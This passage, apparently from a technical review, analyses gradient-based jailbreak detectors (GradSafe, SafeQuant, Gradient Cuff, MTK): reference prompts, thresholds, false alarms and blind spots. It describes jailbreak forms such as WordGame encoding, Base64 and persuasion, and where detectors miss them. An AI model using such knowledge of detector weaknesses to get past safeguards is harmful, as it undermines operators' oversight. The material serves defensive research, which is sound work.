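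The experiments also leave open whether examples work better on the model that wrote them. Zhang and colleagues used the same examples, written by GPT-5, throughout. On a ten-point scale, 6.0% of attack prompts passed with Llama-3-8B as the grader and 18.5% with Vicuna-13B. Vicuna may be a worse grader, or it might have done better with examples it wrote itself. Testing it with its own examples would have distinguished these explanations.

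### Generating a reference set

A defender could adapt SelfGrader's procedure to gradients. The list of harm categories should come from the operator's policy, because a model asked to propose the list will tend to leave out harms it does not recognise. The model then writes the same number of drafts for each category, perhaps twenty for every three or four the operator expects to keep. The operator records how often the model refuses, since a category with many refusals will need prompts from another source. The drafts can be plain requests. Examples of jailbreak forms can come from attacks that the operator's security staff have already collected, so no new ones need to be written.

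Each harmful draft should also have a harmless counterpart of similar length and style. The study that filtered RedTeam-2K used GPT-OSS-120B to rewrite all 1,492 harmful requests as safe ones. With such pairs, a writer's favourite phrases appear in both harmful and safe prompts, so they cannot distinguish the two. GradSafe's two storyteller prompts provide the same control for a single role.

The operator then removes drafts that repeat one another in wording or meaning, comparing them across categories as well as within each one. A request for a false news report about a bank and one about a phone company use different words, but including both may add little to the set.

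The label check should establish whether each remaining draft violates the policy and whether the protected model refuses it. Harmful prompts that the model refuses are the best candidates for the unsafe gradient reference. Harmful prompts that it answers should stay out of the average, because their gradients are likely to resemble those of harmless requests, but they belong on a list of harms that need another safeguard. Harmless prompts that the model refuses are useful safe references because they are the most likely to cause false alarms. Xie and colleagues do not report whether Llama-2 refuses every prompt in their harmful pool, and a chat model might answer some of them, such as the request for an article disputing global warming.

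Someone other than the writer must judge whether a request is harmful. In SelfGrader's procedure, GPT-5 checks its own drafts, so only the reading by Zhang and colleagues is independent. If a first check misses 10% of wrong labels and an independent second check also misses 10%, about 1% remain. If the second checker makes the same mistakes as the first, 10% remain. There are few prompts, so it is sensible to have people do at least one check. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) found that language models given a few graded examples did not detect risk equally well in prompts and responses, and that calibration on data did not remove the difference.

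A wrong label does the most damage in a small set. Suppose the gradients of harmful prompts have a similarity of 0.25 with one another, as do the gradients of one kind of harmless prompt, and the two groups are unrelated. If one of these harmless prompts is included among the harmful references, the scores change as follows.

| Harmful references | New harmful prompt, all labels correct | New harmful prompt, one label wrong | Harmless prompt of the mislabelled kind |
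|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

With two references, the detector can no longer distinguish the harmful prompt from the harmless one. With ten, the error hardly matters.

Drafts that look different can still have nearly the same gradient, so the operator should also measure what each one adds. Let $K$ be the matrix of cosine similarities between the references already chosen, averaged over the model's slices, and $k$ the vector of a new draft's similarities to them. The share of the draft's gradient that the existing references cannot reproduce is

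$$1 - k^\top K^{-1} k.$$

For example, suppose two references have a similarity of 0.25. A draft with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to them adds only 0.18, so it is close to redundant, while a draft with a similarity of 0.25 to both adds 0.90. A draft with a value near 1 should be checked, because it may represent a new kind of harm or may be a mislabelled harmless prompt, and the operator cannot tell which from the value alone. If it is a new kind of harm, the operator may need a separate reference for it, since a single average would hide it.

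Finally, the reference prompts must be separate from the test data. Comparing the wording catches copies but misses the same request in different words. A model that writes reference prompts may also have seen public benchmarks during training. The safest test uses unpublished prompts that people wrote for it. The model that wrote the references should not also write the test, because shared habits of phrasing would make detection look easier than it is. Synthetic prompts are also risky for choosing a threshold. Sheta and colleagues found that thresholds set on synthetic harmless conversations failed on real ones.

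### What the model leaves out of its own prompts

Another problem with letting the protected model write the prompts is that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write them, probably most often for the harms it recognises best. Suppose it produces 16 of 20 drafts about false news but only 2 of 20 about weapons. If the operator uses every draft and the two kinds have unrelated gradients of equal length, a new weapons request scores only 0.12 against the average gradient. Equal quotas would fix this, but someone else would have to write the missing prompts. A version of the model without safety training would refuse less, but it has different weights, so the prompts would no longer be self-generated.

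Models also tend to repeat themselves. Of the seven harmful requests that ChatGPT may have drafted for GradSafe's pool, five concern false information. This is only weak evidence of repetition, because people helped write the pool, Llama-2 did not, and the borrowed fake-news prompt may have steered the drafting towards this subject. If a model always phrased harmful requests in the same way, their gradients would also be highly similar, and an operator could mistake this similarity for a strong common signal of harm. Harmless counterparts written by the same model would reveal the mistake, because their gradients would be highly similar to the reference too.

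The hardest gaps to find come from harms that the model does not recognise. It won't write prompts about them unasked, and if a person supplies the category, it may write versions that are too mild or label them harmless. Prompts by other writers would not necessarily fix the detector. If the protected model would readily answer a harmful request, there is no refusal for the gradient on "Sure" to counteract, whoever wrote the request. But with an outside writer's prompt, the operator could at least see that the model answers it and that the detector gives it a low score. With self-generated references, and especially with a self-generated test, the operator would see neither. The main drawback of self-generation may therefore be that it hides weaknesses the detector would have anyway.

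### What self-generation might gain

Prompts that a model writes itself use wording to which the model assigns high probability. This could reduce the gradient variation caused by odd phrasing and make the refusal-related part clearer. However, attackers do not write in the model's style, so references in ordinary users' language, with spelling mistakes and unusual phrasing, might resemble attacks more closely.

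The other benefit is that the set is easy to replace. An operator could generate a new one every week, or whenever the policy changes. This would help when a reference prompt has leaked into a test set, and it would let the operator add categories quickly. Replacing the set would do less for secrecy. By the earlier formula, two new sets of ten prompts with $r = 0.25$ give averages with a similarity of 0.77, so an attacker who had learned last week's reference would still know most of this week's. If the weights are public, the attacker can also generate prompts from the same model. When the model changes, the operator can keep the old prompts and recompute their gradients.

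### An experiment that would settle the question

Comparing self-generated prompts with GradSafe's pool would not be enough, because the two sets would differ in subject, style and quality as well as in who wrote them. A better experiment would use at least two safety-trained models, A and B, and have each write references for both. People would write a third group of sets. All writers would get the same categories and the same number of places per category, and the same people would check the labels. The results might look like these invented ROC-AUC values:

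| Writer of the references | Detector on model A | Detector on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Model B | 0.86 | 0.82 |

On model A, self-generated prompts do better than B's prompts by 0.04, so an experiment on A alone would suggest that self-generation helps. On model B, self-generated prompts do worse than A's by 0.02. On average, using the same model as writer and detector improves results by only 0.01. Most of the apparent gain on A comes from A writing better prompts for both models.

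Each writer would need to write many independent sets, because results vary with the choice of prompts. The spread in GradSafe's AUPRC suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 for independent sets of five harmful prompts. With twenty sets per writer, the difference between two writers' average AUPRCs would have a standard error of about 0.01, just small enough to detect a difference of 0.02. The extra sets would add little work, since the experimenter could reuse the test prompts' gradients.

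The experiment should include two versions of each self-generated set. One would keep the gaps left by refusals, as an operator would get it without extra work, and the other would fill them with prompts written by people. Comparing the two would show how much the refusals affect detection. People should write the test prompts, which should cover both harms that each model answers and harms it refuses, with detection rates reported separately for the two groups at the same false positive rate. If self-generated references did as well as human ones on refused harms, they would be a reasonable lower-effort substitute there. If references from every source did poorly on answered harms, that would suggest a limit of the gradient signal that changing who writes the prompts could not fix.

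## Labelled training sets and detectors without reference prompts

A developer can define harm for a detector with a handful of reference prompts, train the detector on thousands of labelled prompts, or use no harmful prompts and rely on the model's own refusals. Researchers have published detectors of all three kinds, but these differ in so many other ways that it is hard to tell how much the extra examples help.

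### Learning a weight for each slice

Xie and colleagues also built a trained version of their detector, GradSafe-Adapt. It keeps GradSafe's four reference prompts, selected slices and cosine similarities, but learns a weight for each similarity by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_{i \in C} w_i \cos\big(g_i(p), \bar g_i\big).$$

Suppose a jailbreak has similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 on two slices, and a harmless question has 0.1 and 0.5. With equal weights, they get the same score. If the first slice is more reliable on the labelled data and training gives the slices weights of 3 and 1, the jailbreak scores 1.6 and the question 0.8.

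The labels change the weights but not the reference gradients. If a new kind of jailbreak had a gradient at right angles to the reference on every slice, $z$ would equal $b$ whatever the weights were.

Xie and colleagues trained GradSafe-Adapt's weights on ToxicChat's training half, about 5,000 prompts. On the test half, AUPRC rose from GradSafe's 0.755 to 0.816, but F1 rose only from 0.707 to 0.725, because recall rose to 0.872 while precision fell to 0.620. GradSafe-Adapt caught about 75 more harmful prompts than GradSafe but also flagged about 116 more benign ones. AUPRC is the better evidence of improvement because it doesn't depend on the detectors' thresholds.

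GradSafe-Adapt, using 20% of the training data, did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it in addition to Llama Guard's original training examples. That 20% is roughly 1,000 prompts, of which about 70 would be harmful if the training half has the same mix as the test half. Training a small classifier on gradient similarities therefore takes less labelled data than fine-tuning a whole model to similar performance.

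However, labels did not make up for coarse features. When Xie and colleagues skipped slice selection and gave the regression one similarity per named block of weights, its AUPRC was 0.731, lower than GradSafe achieved without labels.

It is unclear how well the learned weights would work on other data. GradSafe-Adapt fits about 200,000 weights to 5,000 prompts, so many weightings could match the training labels perfectly, and some will rely on peculiarities of ToxicChat. XSTest has no training set, and Xie and colleagues did not test the ToxicChat weights on it.

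### How SafeQuant works

Padakandla and colleagues replaced the reference comparison in their detector, SafeQuant. It also pairs each prompt with "Sure" and computes the gradient, but only for the last five of the model's blocks (layers). It takes the gradients of the seven weight matrices in each block, transposes them where needed so that they share a dimension of 4,096, and stacks them. For Llama 3 8B, this gives about 266,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or just over a billion numbers per prompt.

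SafeQuant then sets the 200 gradients with the largest absolute values in each row to 1 and the rest to 0. If it kept only the largest two, the row (0.1, −0.9, 0.3, 0.7) would become (0, 1, 0, 1). The result records where the large gradients are but not their size or sign.

SafeQuant then compresses this pattern. It splits the 4,096 columns into 16 groups of 256 and uses k-means clustering to sort the rows within each group into 20 clusters by similarity. It keeps only the average, or centroid, of each cluster, so each prompt is represented by 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers.

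Finally, a support vector machine classifies the list. This is a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of labelled examples. With the kernel that SafeQuant uses, its score for a prompt with list $x$ is

$$b + \sum_j \alpha_j y_j \exp\big(-\gamma \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2\big),$$

where $x_j$ is a training prompt's list, $y_j$ is 1 if that prompt is harmful and −1 if it is safe, and training sets the weights $\alpha_j$, many of which may be zero. SafeQuant flags the prompt if the score is positive.

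SafeQuant compares each new prompt with stored training prompts, so its training set works like a large reference set, although Padakandla and colleagues present the method as needing no reference pairs. Unlike GradSafe, SafeQuant keeps the examples separate, so a rare form of attack isn't lost in an average.

The compression step may be flawed because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily and SafeQuant runs it anew for every prompt. Two prompts with the same centroids, (1, 0) and (0, 1), could produce the lists (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which differ in every position. Padakandla and colleagues do not describe a step that puts the centroids in a consistent order. This might explain why accuracy on one dataset varied so unevenly with the number of clusters, from 67% with 10 to 87% with 20 and 73% with 40.

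### The same form in training and testing

Padakandla and colleagues compared SafeQuant with GradSafe on two types of jailbreak, using Llama 3 8B. WordGame prompts replace the revealing words in a request with unrelated ones and give the model a key for decoding them. The researchers made 600 harmful and 600 safe prompts in this form. They sampled 1,000 persuasive and role-play prompts from WildJailbreak. They trained SafeQuant on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They also tried a version that keeps 200 randomly chosen gradient values per row instead of marking the largest.

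| Detector | WordGame precision | WordGame recall | WordGame F1 | WildJailbreak F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| SafeQuant, random values | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| SafeQuant | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The comparison is unequal because SafeQuant was trained on 960 WordGame prompts, while GradSafe had no WordGame prompts among its reference prompts. Padakandla and colleagues attribute SafeQuant's success on WordGame partly to its "multiple training examples".

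The version with random values supports this explanation. On WildJailbreak, it did almost as well as the full method, so the choice of gradients contributed little there. On WordGame, it accounts for 0.42 of the 0.57 improvement over GradSafe. However, this version differs from GradSafe in its layers, compression and classifier as well as its training data, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the examples.

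The F1 scores also exaggerate the gap. If half the WordGame test prompts were harmful, a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.67, almost three times GradSafe's. With that split, the reported precision and recall would imply that GradSafe flagged 14% of the harmful prompts and 8% of the safe ones, while SafeQuant flagged 78% and 17%. GradSafe separates these prompts poorly, but a fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false positive rate.

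Padakandla and colleagues also tested SafeQuant on kinds of harm missing from its training data. They trained it on five of six categories of WordGame prompt and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy ranged from 86% for economic harm to 97% for physical harm. In a similar test with persuasive prompts from JailBreakV-28k, accuracy was 95% to 98% across five categories. These tests change the subject of the request but keep its form, so they don't show how well SafeQuant would detect a new type of jailbreak.

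The results are also surprisingly high, since unfamiliar categories should be harder. Accuracy on the held-out tests averages 91% over the six WordGame categories, while the precision and recall on the ordinary WordGame test imply an accuracy of about 80%. One possible reason is that the held-out tests contained only harmful prompts. Accuracy would then equal recall, and a detector that flagged every WordGame prompt would score 100%. Padakandla and colleagues do not say whether these tests included safe prompts.

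### What trained detectors learn

Research on internal activations gives a reason to doubt tests whose prompts have the same form as the training prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the activations of several models. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. But with Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on harmful prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset recognised only 7.5% of the harmful requests in a different dataset, HarmBench.

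The same classifier flagged 5.8% of instructions from Dolly, a benign dataset, almost as often as it flagged harmful requests. A badly placed threshold therefore does not explain this failure.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of the requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. A classifier on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions of AdvBench requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the classifier got 96% right, so it had evidently relied on the phrasing of the requests. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases also did well when the training and test data came from the same datasets, with accuracies between 84% and 100%.

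SafeQuant might avoid some of these problems because it uses gradients instead of activations, and because its safe WordGame prompts share the attack's template, so it can't identify the harmful ones by the template alone. The WildJailbreak test lacks this control. Its safe and harmful prompts differ considerably in wording, according to Padakandla and colleagues. A word-counting classifier trained on the same 800 prompts would show how much of SafeQuant's result on WildJailbreak required gradients.

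A stricter test holds out a whole dataset, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did for classifiers of malicious prompts. ROC-AUC reached 0.997 on new prompts from the same sources as the training data, but these same-source tests overestimated performance on unseen datasets by at least eight percentage points.

SafeQuant's result on XSTest may be a test of this kind. XSTest has no official training set, and Padakandla and colleagues do not say what data they used to train the classifier for it. SafeQuant had an F1 of 0.85 there, below the 0.90 of GradSafe, which uses four reference prompts. If SafeQuant's training data came from elsewhere, XSTest was the one benchmark where it had no examples from the same source.

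### Gradient Cuff: no harmful examples

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, took the opposite approach and stored no harmful prompts. Their detector checks how often the model refuses a prompt and how easily small changes to the prompt alter that rate. It samples $N$ replies to the prompt $x$ and looks for any of ten phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot". The estimated refusal loss is the share of replies without such a phrase:

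$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if reply $i$ contains a refusal phrase and 0 otherwise. If $f(x)$ is below 0.5, the model refused more than half the time, and the detector blocks the prompt.

Jailbreaks that prevent most refusals pass this first step. For the second, Gradient Cuff adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token and samples new replies. It repeats this with $P$ random vectors $u_i$ and estimates the gradient as

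$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i,$$

where $x + \mu u_i$ stands for the prompt with $\mu u_i$ added to each embedding. The detector blocks the prompt if the length of $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold. For example, if the model never refuses the original prompt but refuses four times in ten after one such change, $f$ falls from 1 to 0.6. With $\mu = 0.02$, the slope in that direction is −20.

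Unlike GradSafe's gradient, this one is taken with respect to the prompt's embedding rather than the model's weights. It needs no backward pass, and only its length is used. Hu and colleagues found that the refusal loss changed more steeply around harmful prompts than around benign ones. They set the threshold on benign prompts so that the two steps together would block at most a chosen share of them, usually 5%. At 5%, if the first step blocked 12 of 1,000 benign prompts, the second could block up to 38 more.

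They tested the method on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, each rewritten by six kinds of attack, and on 100 benign prompts.

| Model | Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama Guard 2 | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | First step only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Both steps | 74.3% | 3.4% |
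| Vicuna-7B | Llama Guard 2 | 77.3% | 4.0% |

These rates also include prompts that pass the detector but are then refused by the model. Without any detector, Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks, so the rates are not comparable with GradSafe's recall.

On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff did about as well as Llama Guard 2, a later version of Llama Guard. On Llama-2 it did better, but only because of requests encoded in Base64, of which it stopped 80% and Llama Guard 2 stopped 4%. Both averaged about 90% over the other five attacks. These results support a weaker claim than Hu and colleagues' statement that Gradient Cuff "consistently stands out" even against trained detectors. Still, a detector that used no harmful examples matched one trained on many, which suggests that a model's own refusals contain much of the information that labels would provide.

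The improvement from the second step may not depend on steepness. Estimates of $f$ from ten replies are noisy. If the model refused a prompt 30% of the time regardless of small changes, two estimates would typically differ by about 0.2 by chance, giving an estimated slope of about 10. A benign prompt that the model never refuses would always have an estimated slope of 0. The second step might therefore mainly detect prompts that the model sometimes refuses. Hu and colleagues could have tested this by using all the samples on the unchanged prompt and lowering the cut-off for refusals until the false positive rate was the same.

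Gradient Cuff also needs a lot of computation. With $N = P = 10$, it samples up to 110 replies per prompt. Even when Hu and colleagues processed these in parallel, a prompt took about 11 times as long as without the detector. The first step blocks many attacks after ten replies, but most benign prompts go through both steps, so the delay mostly affects ordinary users.

In a later comparison by Padakandla and colleagues, Gradient Cuff had an F1 of 0.73 on WildJailbreak and 0.59 on WordGame. Its precision on WordGame was 0.50, so if half the test prompts were harmful, it flagged safe and harmful prompts at the same rate. This is a weakness of the method, because if the model's refusals don't reflect what the disguised words mean, setting a different threshold on benign data can't correct for that. But the detector's settings also seem to have been too strict. Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, a set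 of exam questions, fell from 54% to 35% with Gradient Cuff. If the detector blocked questions regardless of whether the model would have answered them correctly, it blocked about 35% of them, far more than the intended 5%.

### Separating the examples from the features

On WordGame, the published results fill only two of the four cells needed to separate the effect of the examples from that of the method:

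| Features and classifier | Four general prompts | 960 WordGame prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe's | F1 of 0.23 | Not tested |
| SafeQuant's | Not tested | F1 of 0.80 |

Training GradSafe-Adapt on the same 960 prompts would provide one of the missing results. If its F1 rose to 0.75, the training examples would explain most of SafeQuant's advantage. If it stayed near 0.3, the features or the classifier would matter more. Padakandla and colleagues compared SafeQuant only with the untrained version of GradSafe, although the trained version already existed.

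The comparison on ToxicChat is closer to fair, because SafeQuant apparently trained on the same half of the data as GradSafe-Adapt. SafeQuant reached an F1 of 0.85 and GradSafe-Adapt 0.725. Their recall was nearly the same, but SafeQuant wrongly flagged about 56 benign prompts and GradSafe-Adapt about 196. So the method made a large difference even though the labels were similar. GradCoo gives further evidence that features matter. Yang and colleagues used GradSafe's four prompts and no labels, and raised AUPRC on ToxicChat by 0.034, more than half of the 0.061 that GradSafe-Adapt gained from 5,000 labelled prompts.

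These results suggest that better features can sometimes replace additional examples on ordinary traffic. Examples may matter more for an unfamiliar form such as WordGame, but no experiment has measured their effect separately. Such an experiment would change only the prompts and keep the features and scoring rule fixed. One series of runs would increase the number of prompts from four to a thousand without changing the mix of forms. Another would keep the number at, say, 100 and increase the number of forms from one to five. Every detector would be tested on the same prompts, including jailbreaks in a form absent from all the sets and harmless prompts in that same form, with its threshold adjusted to give the same false positive rate.

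## Benign prompts, thresholds and changes of model

Benign prompts have two uses in a gradient-based detector. They serve as safe references that help GradSafe choose which slices to compare, and as calibration data for the threshold, which the operator sets so that few benign prompts score above it.

Xie and colleagues found that GradSafe's AUPRC barely changed when they swapped the safe references, but the choice of calibration data can still strongly affect which prompts are flagged. If new safe references raised every score by 0.05, the scores would keep their order and the AUPRC would stay the same, yet every benign prompt that had scored between 0.20 and 0.25 would now exceed GradSafe's cut-off of 0.25.

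To set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate with 200 calibration prompts, an operator sorts their scores and puts the cut-off between the tenth and eleventh highest. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes such a calibration, using 200 prompts from the Dolly dataset. With so few prompts, the standard error of the rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%. In the paper's tests of five detectors on two models, the rates on new benign prompts ranged from 3% to 9%. A larger calibration set would reduce this error, but it would not help if real users write differently from the people who wrote the calibration prompts.

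### Synthetic and real conversations

To measure how much the benign data matter, Sheta and colleagues scored the same 537 human-written jailbreaks against two sets of harmless conversations. One set had 183 conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on everyday topics such as cooking, travel and hobbies. The other had 2,000 from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the synthetic set and then applied it to WildChat. One version of the detector scored windows of up to three consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. Another joined all the user messages and scored them once.

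| Scoring | Benign set | ROC-AUC | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-message windows | Synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| Three-message windows | WildChat | 0.76 | 90.9% |
| All messages joined | Synthetic | 0.98 | 15.3% |
| All messages joined | WildChat | 0.74 | 90.7% |

The F1 of 0.974 on the synthetic set implies that the three-message version caught 525 of the 537 attacks and raised 16 false alarms. The WildChat test uses the same attacks with the same scores, so this version caught 525 again, but it raised 1,817 false alarms. Only 22% of its alarms in that test were correct, barely more than the 21% from flagging every conversation.

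The synthetic conversations are also shorter. Most have two user messages, while 1,260 of the WildChat conversations have more than three. The extra messages give a conversation more chances to exceed the threshold, but they can't explain most of the false alarms. Even if the detector flagged all 1,260, it must also have flagged at least 557 (75%) of the other 740. The version that joins all messages gives each conversation only one score, yet its false positive rate rose almost as much.

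Some of the WildChat conversations are not clearly benign. In a manual check, Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates and role-play tests of the model's safety, which they kept because real traffic contains them. They do not say how many. If a fifth of the set were mislabelled attacks and the detector flagged all of them, the false positive rate on the rest would still be 89%. If the mislabelled conversations scored like the other attacks, they would have to make up 46% of the set to explain the drop in ROC-AUC from 0.98 to 0.76.

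Sheta and colleagues probably caused more false alarms on WildChat by choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 on the synthetic test. F1 counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally, and the synthetic test contains almost three attacks for every benign conversation, so there are fewer chances for false alarms. The best threshold for F1 on such a mixture is therefore lower than an operator with mostly harmless traffic would want. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on the synthetic set would have flagged fewer WildChat conversations, but Sheta and colleagues do not report how many.

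A different benign set can have a similar effect on a detector that doesn't use gradients. JailDAM learns what benign inputs look like from embeddings of their text and images. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports that JailDAM's ROC-AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.71 when the test included benign data from unfamiliar fields, such as questions about medical images. Recall changed little, from 98% to 95%, but precision fell from 95% to 57%.

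Real conversations are therefore the better calibration data, but unlabelled logs may contain attacks, which can push the threshold too high. Suppose that 0.5% of the logged conversations are attacks and all of them get high scores. An operator who sets the threshold to flag 1% of the log will flag only about 0.5% of the benign conversations, and will miss some attacks that a lower threshold would have caught. The error is small if the operator aims to flag 5%. With a target of 0.5%, the attacks could make up all the flagged conversations, so someone would have to read and label the highest-scoring conversations before setting the threshold.

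Sheta and colleagues also recommend thresholds that depend on the length of the conversation. If each message of a benign conversation had an independent 3% chance of exceeding the threshold, a conversation of two messages would raise a false alarm 6% of the time and one of ten messages 26% of the time. Separate thresholds for short and long conversations would even out these false-alarm rates. Long conversations are not inherently harder to classify, since three-message windows reached a ROC-AUC of 0.84 on those with seven or more user messages, compared with 0.76 over all lengths. Sheta and colleagues did not test length-dependent thresholds, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

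### Trying to subtract the benign part

If ordinary conversation adds noise to the gradient, removing the part that benign conversations share might make attacks easier to detect. Sheta and colleagues tried this in two ways, both with three-message windows.

| Method | Attacks | Benign conversations | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged detector | 537 | 2,000 | 0.761 |
| Context baseline, raw difference | 537 | 2,000 | 0.667 |
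| Context baseline, projected difference | 537 | 2,000 | 0.717 |
| Context baseline, ratio | 537 | 2,000 | 0.675 |
| Unchanged detector, pilot | 120 | 120 | 0.779 |
| Benign directions removed, pilot | 120 | 120 | 0.704 |

The first approach compared each window with a baseline for its conversational context. All three versions of it did worse than the unchanged detector, by margins too large to be chance given the number of conversations. The pilot instead estimated the directions in which benign gradients lie, removed them, and compared what was left with the unsafe reference. This lowered ROC-AUC by 0.075. By a standard approximation, each ROC-AUC in the pilot has a standard error of about 0.03, so the loss is probably real but its size is uncertain.

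Sheta and colleagues conclude that benign conversations and attacks overlap in the gradient. Removing a direction they share can then erase the difference between them. Suppose the unsafe reference is (1, 2), an attack has the gradient (1, 3) and a harmless conversation has (2, 1). Their cosine similarities with the reference are 0.99 and 0.80, so the detector ranks them correctly. If benign gradients vary mostly along the second coordinate and the detector removes it, the reference becomes 1, the attack 1 and the harmless conversation 2. All three now point the same way, so the attack and the harmless conversation both have a similarity of 1 with the reference.

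These trials do not rule out every form of subtraction. Sheta and colleagues report no trial of subtraction with single-message windows, which work better on Llama 3.1. These windows contain less unrelated text, so there might be less to subtract. GradCoo uses benign gradients differently, scoring a prompt by its similarity to the unsafe reference relative to a safe one, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on single prompts.

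### What the error rates mean when attacks are rare

The best version of GradSafe in these tests scored each user message separately. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, it caught 50.8% of the attacks. At the same false positive rate, scoring three-message windows caught 40.0%, and scoring joined messages caught 32.0%.

Suppose an operator uses the best version on 100,000 conversations, of which one in 1,000 is an attack. The detector catches about 51 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless conversations, so about 0.5% of its alarms are correct. In the test, 58% of the alarms were correct, because more than a fifth of the conversations were attacks.

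| Share of attacks in traffic | Correct alarms per 100,000 conversations | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 508 | 9,900 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 9,990 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.05% |

An operator who blocked every flagged conversation would therefore turn away one harmless user in ten and still miss half the attacks. The score could be more useful for choosing which conversations get a slower, more accurate check. That check would cover only about 10% of the traffic, and attacks would be five times as common there as in the traffic overall, but it could not catch the attacks that the gradient detector had missed.

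If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, with no loss of recall, for half the alarms to be correct. That rate equals one false alarm in the 2,000 conversations of the WildChat set, too few for a reliable estimate. A tester would need about 6,000 benign conversations with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.05%.

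Recall would also fall at such a strict threshold. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports that MTK caught 95% of GCG attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. The last figure is very uncertain, because the test sets contain only 500 benign prompts and 0.1% of 500 is half a prompt. This comparison does not include GradSafe.

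### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Harmless prompts are more likely to raise false alarms when they mention violence, crime or drugs. A shop owner, for example, might ask about common shoplifting methods in order to prevent theft. MTK's developers call such requests pseudo-malicious prompts. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary prompts from Dolly, then tested it on alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for models that refuse too much. They repeated the test after adding some OR-Bench prompts to each detector's benign training data.

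| Detector | GCG attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| GradSafe, with added prompts | 67% | 5% | 8% |
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| Gradient Cuff, with added prompts | 85% | 4% | 8% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

GradSafe flagged alarming prompts about twice as often as ordinary ones. With 500 prompts of each type, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The rerun by Chiniya and colleagues fits this pattern, since GradSafe raised false alarms far more often on XSTest's safe prompts than on ToxicChat's.

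A false positive rate averaged over all traffic can hide this problem. If one benign prompt in 20 contained alarming words, GradSafe's overall rate would be 4.25%, only slightly above the 4% for ordinary prompts. But nurses, security staff and others who regularly ask such questions would face twice as many false alarms as everyone else. An operator can see this only by measuring the rate for these prompts separately.

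Adding alarming prompts to the benign data barely helped GradSafe. The change from 9% to 8% is five prompts out of 500, well within chance, and detection of attacks also fell slightly. According to the paper, as many OR-Bench prompts were added as the detector's training set already contained. GradSafe has no training set apart from its references, so this may have meant only a few extra safe references, but the paper doesn't explain how the rule was applied. The result is still the closest available test of Chiniya and colleagues' suggestion to add sensitive but harmless questions to the safe references, and it gives that suggestion little support.

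The test probably understates GradSafe's false positive rate on harmless prompts that sound alarming, because the MTK paper used only OR-Bench prompts that the model did not refuse. The paper argues that no detector based on the model's internal signals could accept a prompt that the model itself treats as harmful. But users do send prompts that models wrongly refuse, and those are the most likely to cause false alarms. For prompts that the model would answer, the extra false alarms may come from the subject of the request, which also affects the gradient.

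MTK's low rate of 2% is not directly comparable, because a quarter of its 800 benign reference prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied the alarming test prompts. The paper describes calibration to a 5% false positive rate in one place and gives GradSafe's original cut-off of 0.25 in another, so it is unclear which threshold was used for GradSafe. The table fits the first description, since every detector's rate on ordinary prompts is close to 5%.

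### Moving a detector to another model

An operator who replaces the protected model can keep the text of the reference prompts, because any language model can process it. The gradients can't be reused, because they are tied to the old model's weights. Each row slice of an attention matrix has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B but 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, so the cosine similarity between slices from the two models is undefined.

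Two models with weight matrices of the same size can still have incompatible gradients. A layer computes many intermediate values, called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them, would leave the model's text exactly the same but reorder the numbers in its gradient. A gradient of (3, 0) could become (0, 3), and its cosine similarity with a stored reference of (3, 0) would fall from 1 to 0. Nothing makes models trained separately from random starting weights use the same order.

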